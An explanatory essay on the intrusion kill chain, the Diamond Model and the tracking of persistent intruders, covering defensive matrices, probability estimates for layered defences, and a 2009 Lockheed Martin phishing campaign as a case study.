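# The Kill Chain and the Diamond Model: How Computer Security Came to Track Campaigns, and What This Means for Attacks on AI

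## Why patching and virus scanning did not stop persistent intruders

The intrusion kill chain and the Diamond Model are frameworks that computer security analysts use to describe break-ins. The kill chain treats a break-in as a series of steps that an attacker must complete in order, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, set it out in 2011 in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The Diamond Model, which came out of the US Department of Defense in 2013, describes any single step by who attacked, with what tools, through which machines and against whom. Both frameworks are based on the expectation that the attacker will return. Most security products of the time had been designed to stop viruses and worms that spread without anyone directing them.

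### The vocabulary of a break-in

In an email attack, an engineer at an aerospace company might receive a message that seems to come from a colleague, with a document attached. The program that opens the document has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, and the document carries an exploit, code that uses the flaw. When the engineer opens the file, the exploit runs and installs malware, or malicious software. This malware is a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get back into the machine. The backdoor periodically contacts a server on the internet to get instructions, through a channel that analysts call command and control, or C2.

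The company has the usual protections. If the program's maker has published a patch (a correction to the faulty code) and the company has installed it, the exploit fails. Patching cannot stop a zero-day, an attack that uses a flaw before the maker has a fix. Anti-virus software checks files against signatures, which are patterns that match malware somebody has already caught. An intrusion detection system similarly checks network traffic, or the activity of one computer, and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack.

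Suppose the anti-virus software catches the file, and the company deletes it and moves on. A month later another email arrives with the same backdoor but a new sender address and subject. Each attempt is an intrusion, whether or not it succeeds. If analysts judge that both attempts belong to one adversary's effort, they call them a campaign. The shared backdoor is an indicator, meaning information that objectively describes an intrusion. Such facts become threat intelligence once someone has worked on them enough to act on them. NIST's *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as information that provides "the necessary context for decision-making processes".

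### What a patch does to risk

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) treats risk as a function of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, where consequences are the damage. For deliberate attacks, threat is commonly defined as the probability that somebody attacks, and vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds once it is attempted. Vulnerability in this sense is different from a particular flaw in a program.

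In an example from DHS, an attacker must get past staff, who fail to stop one attack in ten, and then security equipment, which fails three times in ten. An attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent. If the chance of anyone attacking is 5 percent, the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15 percent. Patching and virus scanning mainly reduce the 3 percent chance that an attack succeeds, but do little about the 5 percent chance that someone attacks, because they don't address who wants to get in or why.

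A 3 percent chance of success is tolerable when an attack is a single event. But if one attacker makes fifty independent attempts with that chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since the attacker learns from the failures. Cox (2008) made a similar point about terrorism in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*. He argued that fixed probabilities for an intelligent opponent's actions can produce mistaken estimates, because the opponent adapts to the defender. He preferred models in which the defender first predicts the attacker's best response.

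Worms and viruses do not adapt in this way. A worm spreads from machine to machine using much the same code each time. An anti-virus company can therefore use one captured copy to write a signature that protects all its customers, and one patch closes the hole for everyone who installs it. Hutchins and colleagues credit anti-virus technology with significantly reducing the risk from these automated attacks.

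A company can manage the threat from ordinary criminals by being more secure than most. The security writer Bruce Schneier points out in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* that a thief who wants any thousand credit card numbers will pass over a well-defended company for a weaker one. But being more secure than other companies does not help against someone who wants that company's files in particular.

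### The emails of 2005

On 16 June 2005 the British government's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC) warned of attacks by this kind of intruder. Information Age (2005) reported the same day that trojans, malicious programs inside apparently harmless files, were being emailed to government bodies and businesses to obtain commercially sensitive information. Computerwoche's *Trojan e-mails suggest trend toward targeted attacks* put the number of targets at more than 300 departments and companies. The senders forged the return address and chose subjects relevant to the recipient's job, according to the key points copied in Horning's (2005) *UK Critical Infrastructure being Attacked*. The same page quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which officials dated the attacks back at least two years, with victims also in the United States, Canada and Australia.

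The American warning followed three weeks later. In *Targeted Trojan Email Attacks* (2005), US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, said that once the recipient had opened the attachment, an attacker could collect email passwords, scan network drives, break into further machines, download more programs and send documents out. The trojans could send their traffic through the port used for web browsing, which a firewall normally has to leave open.

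Virus scanning failed mainly because the attackers sent each malicious program to only a few people. Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada explained in a note on the same kind of attack that an anti-virus company needs a copy of a program before it can write a signature, and that a program sent to a handful of people is very unlikely to reach the company. The attackers also kept altering their tools. US-CERT listed the names that anti-virus products gave to trojans used since January 2005, including seventeen from Sophos, several of them for variants of the same program.

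Patching would have worked better than virus scanning against the emails in these alerts, because the attachments exploited known vulnerabilities. US-CERT told administrators to install the fixes. Full patching would have protected an office from many of these emails, but it would not have stopped the senders from trying again with something else.

### The advanced persistent threat

The US Air Force's existing name for such attackers was secret. In The CyberWire's *APT (noun)* (2021), Greg Rattray, a retired colonel, recalls having to brief the Air Force's main contractors on intrusions that the military treated as very sensitive. He coined "advanced persistent threat", or APT, to discuss them in an unclassified talk. According to the programme, he did this around 2006, and the term was used in place of Titan Rain, the code name for a set of attacks that the military attributed to the Chinese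 government.

People have argued about the three words ever since. Bejtlich (2010), in *What Is APT and What Does It Want?*, gives the most useful reading. "Advanced" means that the adversary can use anything from a public exploit for a well-known flaw to a custom exploit for a flaw nobody else has found, and picks whatever the target requires, so the known vulnerabilities of 2005 do not count against the label. "Persistent" means that the adversary has been given a mission and keeps as much contact with the victim as the mission needs. "Threat" means organised, funded people rather than a piece of code. Bejtlich leaves out groups that steal money. When a reader asked why, a commenter who was announcing Mandiant's coming report answered that such gangs tend to leave once they have the money, while an APT keeps compromised machines for later use.

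Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, reports in *M-Trends* (2010) that security software detected only 24 percent of the APT malware its investigators had found. All of the backdoors made only outbound connections, and 83 percent of them used the two ports that carry ordinary web traffic, while most security devices examined incoming traffic. The intruders reached about 40 machines in a typical victim's network by logging in with stolen but valid credentials. Such logins involve no malicious file to scan and no flaw to patch. When the intruders noticed a clean-up under way, they set up additional footholds and improved their malware. Most victims first heard of the intrusion from an outsider, usually a law enforcement agency.

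The 24 percent figure probably understates how much malware scanners caught. Mandiant sells investigations, and it collected its samples from organisations whose defences had already failed. An organisation whose scanner had blocked the malware would seldom have called Mandiant. The intruders' use of stolen passwords and their reaction to clean-ups are better evidence, because a higher detection rate would not have changed these methods much.

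Many people disliked the term "APT". In the comments on Bejtlich's post, someone from the research firm Forrester planned to tell clients to ignore it, and someone from the security company Tenable thought "espionage" was already an adequate word. In *APT and why I don't like the term* (2016), Duncan blamed vendors and the media for turning it into a marketing buzzword. These critics have a point about the label, but their objections don't cast doubt on the behaviour that Mandiant described.

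Persistent intruders, and defenders who tracked them, existed long before 2011. Tenable's *APT* (2011) says that such threats are as old as computer networks. It cites Clifford Stoll, who in the 1980s spent months following one intruder through the computers of a laboratory in Berkeley and wrote a book about it. In the early 1990s, Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories kept an intruder busy in a decoy system to watch the intruder's actions. But defenders mostly lacked a routine that an ordinary security team could repeat for every intrusion attempt.

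### Two assumptions

Hutchins and colleagues argue that standard incident response, the work a security team does when something has gone wrong, fails to stop persistent intruders because it relies on two flawed assumptions. The first is that response should happen after the point of compromise, and the second is that the compromise came from a fixable flaw.

Under the first assumption, the aerospace company's team arrives when the backdoor is already running. It removes the backdoor, writes a signature for it and closes the case. It does not work out how the email was put together or which server sent it, so it cannot use those details to block the next email, and an attacker who switches to a different backdoor gets through. Failed attempts get even less attention. If a filter blocks an email because it recognises the sender, the attachment may still hold an exploit that no defender has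 seen before, but a team that investigates only successful break-ins will not look. Hutchins and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because defenders who respond only after a break-in conclude that they will always be too late.

Commercial security products also treat each attack as an individual event, which gives little help against a persistent opponent, according to *Changing the State of HLS Cyber Capacity* (2012) from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Signatures drawn from a single exploit are fragile, because a trivial change to the file can be enough to avoid them.

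The second assumption fails most obviously with zero-days, where no fix exists yet. It also fails when the attacker persuades a person to run the program, or uses a feature that some operating systems had for running code automatically. Even a perfect fix removes only the flaw, and the people who used it still have their orders, servers and other tools.

As an alternative, Hutchins and colleagues propose studying the attacker as well as the flaw. They argue that replacing every tool and server for each attempt would be expensive, so attackers reuse some of them, and defenders can watch for whatever is reused. They describe this as acting on the threat part of risk, which is only partly right under the DHS formula. Blocking an email because it comes from a known hostile server lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds, which reduces vulnerability. It lowers threat only if failure becomes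 so expensive that the attacker tries less often or gives up.

### Earlier models of an attack

The phrase "kill chain" comes from the American military, where it originally described the soldier's own attack. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the six-part sequence in its title to that remark. The aim was speed, because in the Gulf War Iraqi crews had fired their mobile Scud missiles and driven off before American aircraft could find them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) describes an effort to complete the whole sequence in under ten minutes.

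Hutchins and colleagues kept the idea that a failure at any one link interrupts the entire process, but considered it from the target's side. Others had already used chains defensively. Hutchins and colleagues cite work on roadside bombs that modelled everything from the bombers' funding to the explosion, so that intelligence and defensive efforts could focus on each stage. But locating a missile launcher has no clear counterpart in an email attack, so a model of intrusions needed its own steps.

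Computer security had attack trees, which map the ways an attacker can reach a goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. Opening the safe is the root of the tree, and below it are the ways to do it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place. Schneier calls these alternatives OR nodes. An AND node needs all of its parts, as when an eavesdropper must both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud. An analyst who puts a price on every leaf can calculate the cost of the whole attack, because an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the employee is paid well enough that the bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably for hired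 thugs.

A kill chain resembles a single AND node in an attack tree whose parts must happen in order, since removing any part keeps the attacker from reaching the goal. Schneier also insisted that an attack tree is of little use without knowledge of the attackers' skill, money and appetite for risk. An attack tree maps what could happen to one system, but it has no place to record that attempts in March and June went through the same server. Defenders need facts like this when the same people keep coming back.

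Mandiant's "exploitation life cycle" came closest. It drew on real investigations and had seven steps: reconnaissance, initial intrusion, establishing a backdoor, obtaining credentials, installing utilities, a combined step for spreading through the network and stealing data, and maintaining persistence (making the foothold last). Hutchins and colleagues objected that the model did not match defensive measures to the steps and was based on what happens after compromise. The second objection is a little harsh, since the model begins with reconnaissance, but five of the seven steps do come after the break-in, which at the aerospace company means after the engineer has opened the attachment.

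## The seven steps of an intrusion and the defences matched to each

Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The break-in is the fourth step, exploitation. The emailed attack on the aerospace company's engineer would have to get through all seven.

### From choosing a target to taking the files

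In reconnaissance, the attacker chooses a company and looks for people in it who are worth writing to. Conference proceedings and mailing lists reveal email addresses, who knows whom, and who works on which technology. From these the attacker gets a name and a believable reason to write. The company sees almost nothing of this. Its web server records every visit, but Cloppert warned in SANS's *Security Intelligence*, an earlier version of the kill chain, that someone downloading documents to plan an attack looks much like any other visitor. Analysts can occasionally tie a visit to an email that arrives later, and Cloppert calls these cases gems.

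Weaponization means joining an exploit to a backdoor inside a file that the target will open, such as a PDF. Attackers usually do this with a tool on their own machines, where the company cannot watch. But the tool leaves marks in the file, such as the way it hides the exploit code. Cloppert compares these marks to the wiring between a warhead and its detonator, which Soviet and American designers did differently. An analyst can learn to recognise the marks by taking a captured file apart, and they often stay the same when attackers change other things.

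Attackers also have to set up servers, which none of the seven definitions mentions. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a blog post by someone who writes detection rules for companies, suggests watching the public records of new domain names and of the certificates that websites use for encryption. A hostile server can appear in these records before the attacker sends the first email.

Delivery gets the file to the target. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's incident response team most often saw persistent attackers use email attachments, websites and USB sticks. At this step the attacker has to send something into the company, which can keep a copy. An email has a sender, a subject, an attachment and the address of the machine it came through. The engineer may also find the message odd and report it.

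Exploitation runs the attacker's code through a flaw, a deceived user or an automatic feature of the operating system. This can take several rounds. Cloppert describes exploit code that only fetches a larger program, and downloaders that fetch other downloaders, possibly because the attackers are lazy. Each extra round adds a step that can fail. A defender may see a document reader crash or start a program it has no reason to start.

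Installation puts the backdoor on the machine, so the attacker keeps access after the engineer closes the document. It creates files and changes settings, and security software on the machine can detect both.

In the command and control step, the backdoor connects to the attacker's server, and from then on a person can run commands on the engineer's computer. The attacker needs a route out of the network and somebody at the other end. Sometimes the malware doesn't work with the company's network, and the attack ends there by luck. Cloppert saw groups that answered these connections so promptly that they seemed to work in shifts. The company can see the connections if it monitors outgoing traffic.

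Actions on objectives are whatever the attacker broke in to do. Usually the attacker collects files, encrypts them and sends them out, but may also alter data, shut systems down or use the machine to reach others. A defender can see unusual file access in the logs and large transfers leaving the network.

The boundaries between the steps are partly a matter of taste. Cloppert's earlier version had six stages, with no separate installation stage, and it counted spreading through the network as command and control, whereas the 2011 paper counts it as actions on objectives. MITRE's *Active Defense Strategy for Cyber* (2012) ends with "maintain", a step that comes after the attacker has carried out the plan. Cloppert also accepted that some stages overlap or change order. He cared mainly about how far the attacker had got, because this determines the damage and what the team must investigate.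 For MITRE the most important dividing point is exploitation. Defenders can still keep the attacker from getting a foothold before it, but after it they are doing incident response.

### The course-of-action matrix

Hutchins and colleagues match defences to the steps with six verbs from American military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. The seven steps and six verbs form a table of 42 cells, and a defence in a cell is called a course of action. The 2011 paper fills 22 of the cells.

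| Step | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | | | | |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | | | | |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | In-line anti-virus | Queuing | | |
| Exploitation | Host intrusion detection | Patch | Data execution prevention | | | |
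| Installation | Host intrusion detection | "chroot" jail | Anti-virus | | | |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit | DNS redirect | |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | | | Quality of service | Honeypot | |

The exploitation row shows the difference between "detect", "deny" and "disrupt". Host intrusion detection, which monitors a single computer, detects the exploit but does not stop it. A patch denies the exploit by removing the flaw. Data execution prevention disrupts an exploit that has already started by stopping the computer from running code in memory that should hold only data. The "chroot" jail in the row below confines a program to one part of the file system.

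Degrading an attack means slowing it down. A tarpit answers network connections as slowly as it can, and quality-of-service limits on bandwidth slow the theft of large files. Defenders can also deceive the attacker. When the backdoor looks up its server's address, the company can reply with the address of one of its own machines, so that the backdoor connects to the defenders instead. A honeypot is a decoy system like the one Cheswick used to keep his intruder busy.

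Patching is one of 22 entries in the table. The entries are not equally useful, and a patch may stop more attacks than a tarpit. But a company that only patched would have no defence at the other six steps.

The "destroy" column is empty. Hutchins and colleagues do not explain why, but the law is a likely reason. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that companies have very little legitimate room to use offensive techniques, even in self-defence. Wiping an attacker's server would usually mean breaking into it, and the server may belong to another victim. The last row also has nothing under "deny" or "disrupt", so the matrix lists only ways to notice, slow down or mislead an attacker who has got that far.

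Companies are supposed to use the matrix to find gaps and decide what to buy. Hutchins and colleagues say that a complete matrix makes a company resilient, because an attacker who gets past the exploitation row with a new zero-day may still be caught reusing an old server or backdoor. But an entry shows only that the company has a tool. Anti-virus software fills the same cell whether it catches a quarter of the malware or nearly all of it, so the company has to measure performance separately.

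### Working backwards and forwards from a detection

Most detections reveal one step of an attack. Suppose the company's analysts notice the backdoor's traffic to its server. Because the steps come in order, the analysts can assume that the five earlier ones succeeded. They then work backwards, a process Hutchins and colleagues call reconstruction. They trace the traffic to the engineer's computer, where they find the backdoor and then the document that installed it. They trace the document to the email, and use the email to identify the server that sent it and the other people who received it.

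To reconstruct an intrusion, analysts need records that the company kept before it happened. In Tenable's *Breaking Cyber Kill Chains®*, a former incident responder recalls asking breached organisations for their firewall logs and usually being told that they had some of them. When the logs run out, analysts cannot trace the intrusion back any further. Hutchins and colleagues advise that if analysts cannot reconstruct a step, the company should prioritise spending on tools that would let them do so.

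Synthesis works forward from a blocked attack to the steps it never reached. When a filter stops an email, analysts examine the attachment and work out what would have happened if the engineer had opened it, so they can prepare for any new exploit, backdoor or server they find. Cloppert adds that analysts should search old records for signs of what they have just found. The search may turn up an earlier, unnoticed attack that got further than the latest one.

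Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three attempts by one adversary over seven months. In December the defenders detect the weaponization and block the delivery. When they examine what they blocked, they find a zero-day exploit they have no defence against. In March the attacker repackages the same exploit and sends it from new servers. This gets it past both December defences, but at least one other mitigation is in place. By June the defenders have detections and mitigations at every step from weaponization to command and control. A company that counted only break-ins would record zero for all three months, and would miss how weak its early defences were in March and how much they had improved by June.

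### Whether one mitigation is enough

Hutchins and colleagues write that "just one mitigation breaks the chain". Lockheed Martin's web page on the model, *Cyber Kill Chain*, still describes the steps as ones adversaries "must complete". A single mitigation is enough if every step is necessary and the mitigation always works, but most defences stop a step only some of the time.

Suppose that defenders have a 20 percent chance of stopping an attacker at each of the seven steps, independently of the other steps. The attacker then gets through each step with probability 0.8 and through all seven with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. Over ten independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.21)¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

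If the defenders learn enough to stop each step half the time, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.5⁷, about 0.8 percent, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 7.5 percent of the time. These probabilities are low because an attempt must get past all seven defences, and the calculation is valid only if the defences fail independently.

Security products often don't fail independently. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) compared tests of 37 products from 24 vendors, run by NSS Labs, a company that evaluated security products. The largest test used 1,711 exploits. No single product caught everything, and only 3 percent of 606 pairs did. Single network devices missed 5.8 percent of exploits on average. If two devices failed independently, both would miss about 0.3 percent (0.058²), but pairs missed 0.8 percent. A second device was still well worth having, but pairs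 missed more than twice as many exploits as they would have if their failures were independent. Frei argues that most vendors get their information about threats from the same sources and so have the same blind spots. eWEEK reported that eight exploits got past all nine firewalls in the 2013 test.

These tests are old, and they overstate the problem for a defence built on the kill chain. Every product tested was designed to recognise exploits, so it is unsurprising that they failed in similar ways. An audit log can record somebody copying ten thousand files whether or not any product recognised the exploit that let them in. If anything, Frei's numbers support spreading defences across different steps instead of buying two products for the same one.

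Even a small shared blind spot matters, though. In the earlier example, the defenders stop each step half the time. If all their defences miss the same 5 percent of attacks, the chance that one attempt succeeds rises from 0.8 percent to about 5.7 percent, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds rises from 7.5 to about 45 percent. An attacker who finds one of these attacks can also keep using it.

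Attackers can skip steps too. An intruder who logs in from outside with a stolen password may need no weaponized file, exploit or backdoor, which leaves four steps at most. If the intruder has a one-in-two chance of being stopped at each of the four, a single attempt succeeds about 6 percent of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 48 percent of the time. Insiders, who start inside the network, can skip still more steps. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read other users' private information straight from a server. Because the server had to be open to the public, the attackers had few other defences to get past.

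Attackers can also usually complete a step in more than one way. If a company filters its email perfectly, the attacker can still try delivery through an infected website or a USB stick. If an attacker has three routes and defenders have an independent one-in-two chance of blocking each, they block all three only one time in eight. Schneier's attack trees show these alternatives as OR nodes, but a single line of seven steps leaves them out. So the sentence about one mitigation is true when the attacker cannot avoid the step and defenders have blocked every way of completing it. It is too strong for most real defences, and the same paper's advice to fill in the whole matrix is better.

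### Who has the advantage

Hutchins and colleagues argue that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, provided the defenders put countermeasures in place faster than the attackers change their methods. Their claim contradicts a common saying in security, that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, still lists this as one of the attackers' historical advantages.

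Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, had already reversed the saying. He argued that a defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding. An intruder who spreads to more machines leaves more signs, so somebody is more likely to notice a bigger incident. Bianco (2022), in *Five Lies & a Truth*, goes further and calls the saying harmful because it demoralises defenders and leads to bad decisions. In his view, it describes only the point of entry, while an attacker has to avoid detection in every phase of the kill chain.

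The two sayings are compatible because an attacker needs only one successful attempt, but that attempt has to get through every necessary step. If defenders stop each step 20 percent of the time, a break-in is likely within ten attempts, but if they stop each step half the time, all ten usually fail.

Bianco's version overstates what detection achieves. An alarm about the backdoor's traffic helps only if somebody acts on it before the files have left. Bejtlich is more careful, saying that detection depends on how much the security team can see, which the team often can't control because it does not own the computers. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, likes detection because attackers must either become stealthier, which takes time and skill, or get caught. But he warns that a company that overestimates its ability to detect intruders may wrongly conclude that it has rigorously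 shown itself to be safe.

Gaynor would replace the saying with a test based on cost, in which defenders are winning as long as breaking in undetected costs more than the assets are worth. By this test, a defence can help without removing any flaws. Storing passwords in scrambled form makes them less valuable to a thief, and confining a program to a sandbox forces the attacker to find a second flaw to get out. The test is harder to apply to espionage, because a company seldom knows what its designs are worth to a foreign government.

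A failed attempt does an attacker little harm unless it reveals techniques or servers and so makes later attacks harder, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, which collects nine arguments for each side without deciding between them. Hutchins and colleagues rely on this exception. Suppose that the first attempt has a 21 percent chance of success, and that the defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next. The attacker then gets in at least once in ten attempts about 36 percent of the time, and further attempts add almost nothing. Most of the danger lies in the first three attempts. But if the attacker replaces everything that the defenders have learned about, each attempt still has a 21 percent chance, and the chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts is about 90 percent.

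So the claim that attackers have no inherent advantage depends on which side adapts faster and how much money and effort that takes. The 2011 paper does not settle this, and it leaves modelling the intruders' costs and benefits to later research. It also depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who needs one file can stop after one success, while a spy who wants to stay in the network for years has to get back in whenever defenders find and remove the backdoor.

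Defenders with more money are probably better placed to win this race, provided they spend it on defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Additional spending tends to favour the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

Until recently there was little data on whether attackers or defenders were ahead across the internet as a whole. Schneier admits in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* that he could only give a "qualitative hand-wavy answer". He welcomes the figures in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025), which come from security companies' reports. Some of them favour the defenders. By Mandiant's count, organisations took more than 400 days to detect and remove an intruder in 2011 and now take about a dozen. Verizon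 and Mandiant both find that attackers have had to move from easier techniques to harder ones.

Even so, the research firm Cyentia found that median losses per incident were about fifteen times higher than in 2008. Healey and Jain concede that much of their data has problems, and they rely on trends that several sources share. Cyentia also found that since 2008 the largest companies had become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses had become twice as likely. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's result but does not prove it, because attackers may have turned to small firms for other reasons. Lockheed Martin is a large company, so its success in stopping intruders is weak evidence that a small supplier could do the same.

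## How repeated intrusions are linked into one campaign

Defenders can anticipate a returning attacker's next move only if they recognize the attacker. The next email will usually have a different sender and subject, so analysts compare each attempt with earlier ones and look for anything that has stayed the same.

### Three types of indicator

Hutchins and colleagues sort indicators into three types: atomic, computed and behavioural. An atomic indicator loses its meaning if broken into smaller parts. Examples are an email address, an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) and the catalogue number of a vulnerability.

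Analysts derive computed indicators from the data in an incident. The usual example is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Two copies of the same backdoor have the same hash, so a company can search thousands of computers for the file, whatever the attacker named it. A regular expression, a pattern that matches many similar pieces of text, is also a computed indicator.

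A behavioural indicator combines atomic and computed indicators to describe what an intruder does. For example, it might describe an intruder who starts with a backdoor that contacts a particular address at a particular rate and, once access is secure, replaces it with another backdoor whose hash the analysts know.

Indicators go through a cycle. Analysts reveal an indicator by examining an intrusion, or get it from another organisation. It becomes mature when they put it into their tools, for instance by adding a hash to the list that every computer's security software checks. They utilise it when it matches new activity. Investigating that match often reveals more indicators, which go through the same cycle.

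The same cycle can spread mistakes. If analysts list the address of a server that the attacker shares with hundreds of legitimate businesses, the next match may be an innocent email, and whatever the analysts extract from it also goes into the tools. Hutchins and colleagues warn that careless analysts can end up tracking the wrong group or harmless activity. They add that it is difficult to work out which indicator led to which unless the team has kept records.

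### From shared details to a campaign

Analysts often cannot tell that a detail matters until they have seen it more than once, as Cloppert explains in a later SANS article. A strange piece of text inside a backdoor might be unique to one attacker or common to many programs. When analysts compare several intrusions step by step, the details that keep recurring are the campaign's key indicators. Hutchins and colleagues expect these to appear in future attempts too, and advise defenders to build countermeasures around them first.

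No fixed number of matches makes a campaign. Cloppert's team suspected one when at least three attempts shared details that were fairly unusual, hard for the attacker to change and spread over several steps. Several matches are much stronger evidence than one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an unrelated attacker has a 1 in 50 chance of sharing any given detail, and the company has 10,000 malicious emails on file from unrelated attackers. One detail would match about 200 of them by accident. Three independent details would all match a given email with probability 1 in 125,000, so the company should expect 0.08 accidental matches. The details may not be independent, though, because two criminals who bought the same attack kit will share several at once.

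Cloppert's best test of a set of indicators is whether it predicts further intrusions. The analysts probably chose well if the set keeps matching similar intrusions, and probably chose badly if it matches harmless activity or attempts with very different methods. He prefers the word "campaign" to "adversary" because the analysts have grouped several attempts without identifying a person. MITRE's *A New Cyber Defense Playbook*, from July 2012, similarly defines a campaign as intrusion attempts combined with tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the adversary's habitual ways of operating. The Diamond Model later provided a more formal way to group intrusions.

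### Three emails in March 2009

Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with a case from Lockheed Martin. On 3 March 2009 the company's incident response team detected a suspicious email to five employees, who had all received similar emails before. The sender posed as a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) and attached a PDF about nominations to its technical committees. The PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced on 19 February and did not patch until 10 March.

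The attached PDF contained two more files, a harmless PDF and an installer for a backdoor. The attacker had encrypted both with a very simple algorithm. If an employee had opened the attachment, the exploit would have decrypted and run the installer, then displayed the harmless PDF so that nothing seemed wrong. The backdoor would have contacted its control server through valid web requests. The harmless PDF was an exact copy of one on AIAA's website, which revealed part of the attacker's reconnaissance.

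The next day another email came from the same address, this time about a missile defence conference and with a different list of recipients. The team recognised the repeated details and blocked the email. The analysts also recorded the new IP address from which the sender had connected to Yahoo's webmail service.

The email of 23 March had the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", which had nothing to do with aerospace, and a blank body. The sender and recipients were new. The attachment was a PowerPoint file with a zero-day exploit.

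| Step | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: harmless file shown to the reader | AIAA form | Missile defence conference | Celebrity make-up |
| Weaponization: encryption | Algorithm A, key 1 | Algorithm A, key 1 | Algorithm A, **key 2** |
| Delivery: sender | Sender 1 | Sender 1 | **Sender 2** |
| Delivery: IP address used to reach webmail | Address 1 | **Address 2** | Address 2 |
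| Exploitation | PDF flaw | PDF flaw | **PowerPoint zero-day** |
| Installation | Backdoor A | Backdoor A | Backdoor A |
| Command and control | Server A | Server A | Server A |

(Bold marks a new sender, address, key or exploit. The attacker never reached the seventh step.)

Hutchins and colleagues report that defenders detected the third email through its "minimal" overlap with the earlier ones and stopped it at delivery. They do not specify which detail led to the detection. It was most likely the IP address, which was in the email's header, or the encryption algorithm, which a scanner could have recognised in the attachment. The backdoor and the control server matched too, but analysts would have had to decrypt the installer to see this. Changing the key gave the attacker little protection, because it was only 8 bits long and anyone who knew the algorithm could try all 256 possible keys.

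The IP address had first appeared in the email of 4 March. If the team had deleted that email because it recognised the sender, it would not have had the address on file on 23 March.

Lockheed Martin stopped the PowerPoint exploit seven weeks before it could have installed a fix. Microsoft (2009) acknowledged the flaw on 2 April, ten days after the email, and released a patch on 12 May. The patch covered only Windows because the Mac patch was still in testing, according to Microsoft's *MS09-017* (2009). Microsoft's *Investigating the new PowerPoint issue* (2009) describes the exploit samples as the first reliable ones the company had seen attackers use against a fully updated copy of Office 2003 Service Pack 3, which had come out in 2007.

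This is a single success that the company's own analysts chose to publish, with no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the method works. If an attacker changes every detail between two attempts, the analysts will record them as unrelated or miss one, so such a pair cannot appear as a campaign in the company's data.

Ordinary incident response might also have done better here than the argument for campaign tracking implies. The backdoor was identical all three times, so a team that had cleaned up after the first email and written a signature for the backdoor could have caught the third attempt at the installation stage. Hutchins and colleagues accept that this approach may have worked on machines fully under the company's control, but not on a laptop that had left the network, and a new backdoor would have defeated it. The case is good evidence that campaign tracking can stop a zero-day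 before it runs, which a signature for the backdoor could not have done.

### Why attackers reuse things

Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers reuse tools and servers because new ones cost money. In a simple model, a successful theft is worth V to the attacker, replacing a tool or server costs c, and reusing the old one raises the chance of failure by p. The attacker gains from replacing it when p × V is greater than c.

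If the theft is worth $100,000 and a new backdoor costs $20,000, reusing the old one makes sense unless it raises the chance of failure by more than 20 percentage points. Once defenders recognise the old backdoor often enough to pass that threshold, the attacker has to spend the $20,000 or accept more failures, and either outcome helps the defenders.

By this reasoning, an attacker should never reuse an IP address. If a new one costs $10, replacing it pays if reuse raises the chance of failure by more than 1 in 10,000. Yet in March 2009 the attacker sent a new zero-day from an old address. Hutchins and colleagues mention convenience, personal preference and ignorance as reasons for repetition. Ignorance seems plausible here, since a blocked email may look to the sender just like one that nobody opened. So part of the defenders' advantage came from the attacker's carelessness, which is much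 cheaper to correct than the economic argument implies.

Attackers who go after large numbers of victims reuse their exploits. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, a 2018 review of the evidence, reports that they use the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale, and that the exploit kits sold in black markets contain only three or four exploits each. But these attackers can still succeed when good defences protect many of their targets. A spy who wants one company's designs has no other target to turn to, and so has more reason to pay for new parts.

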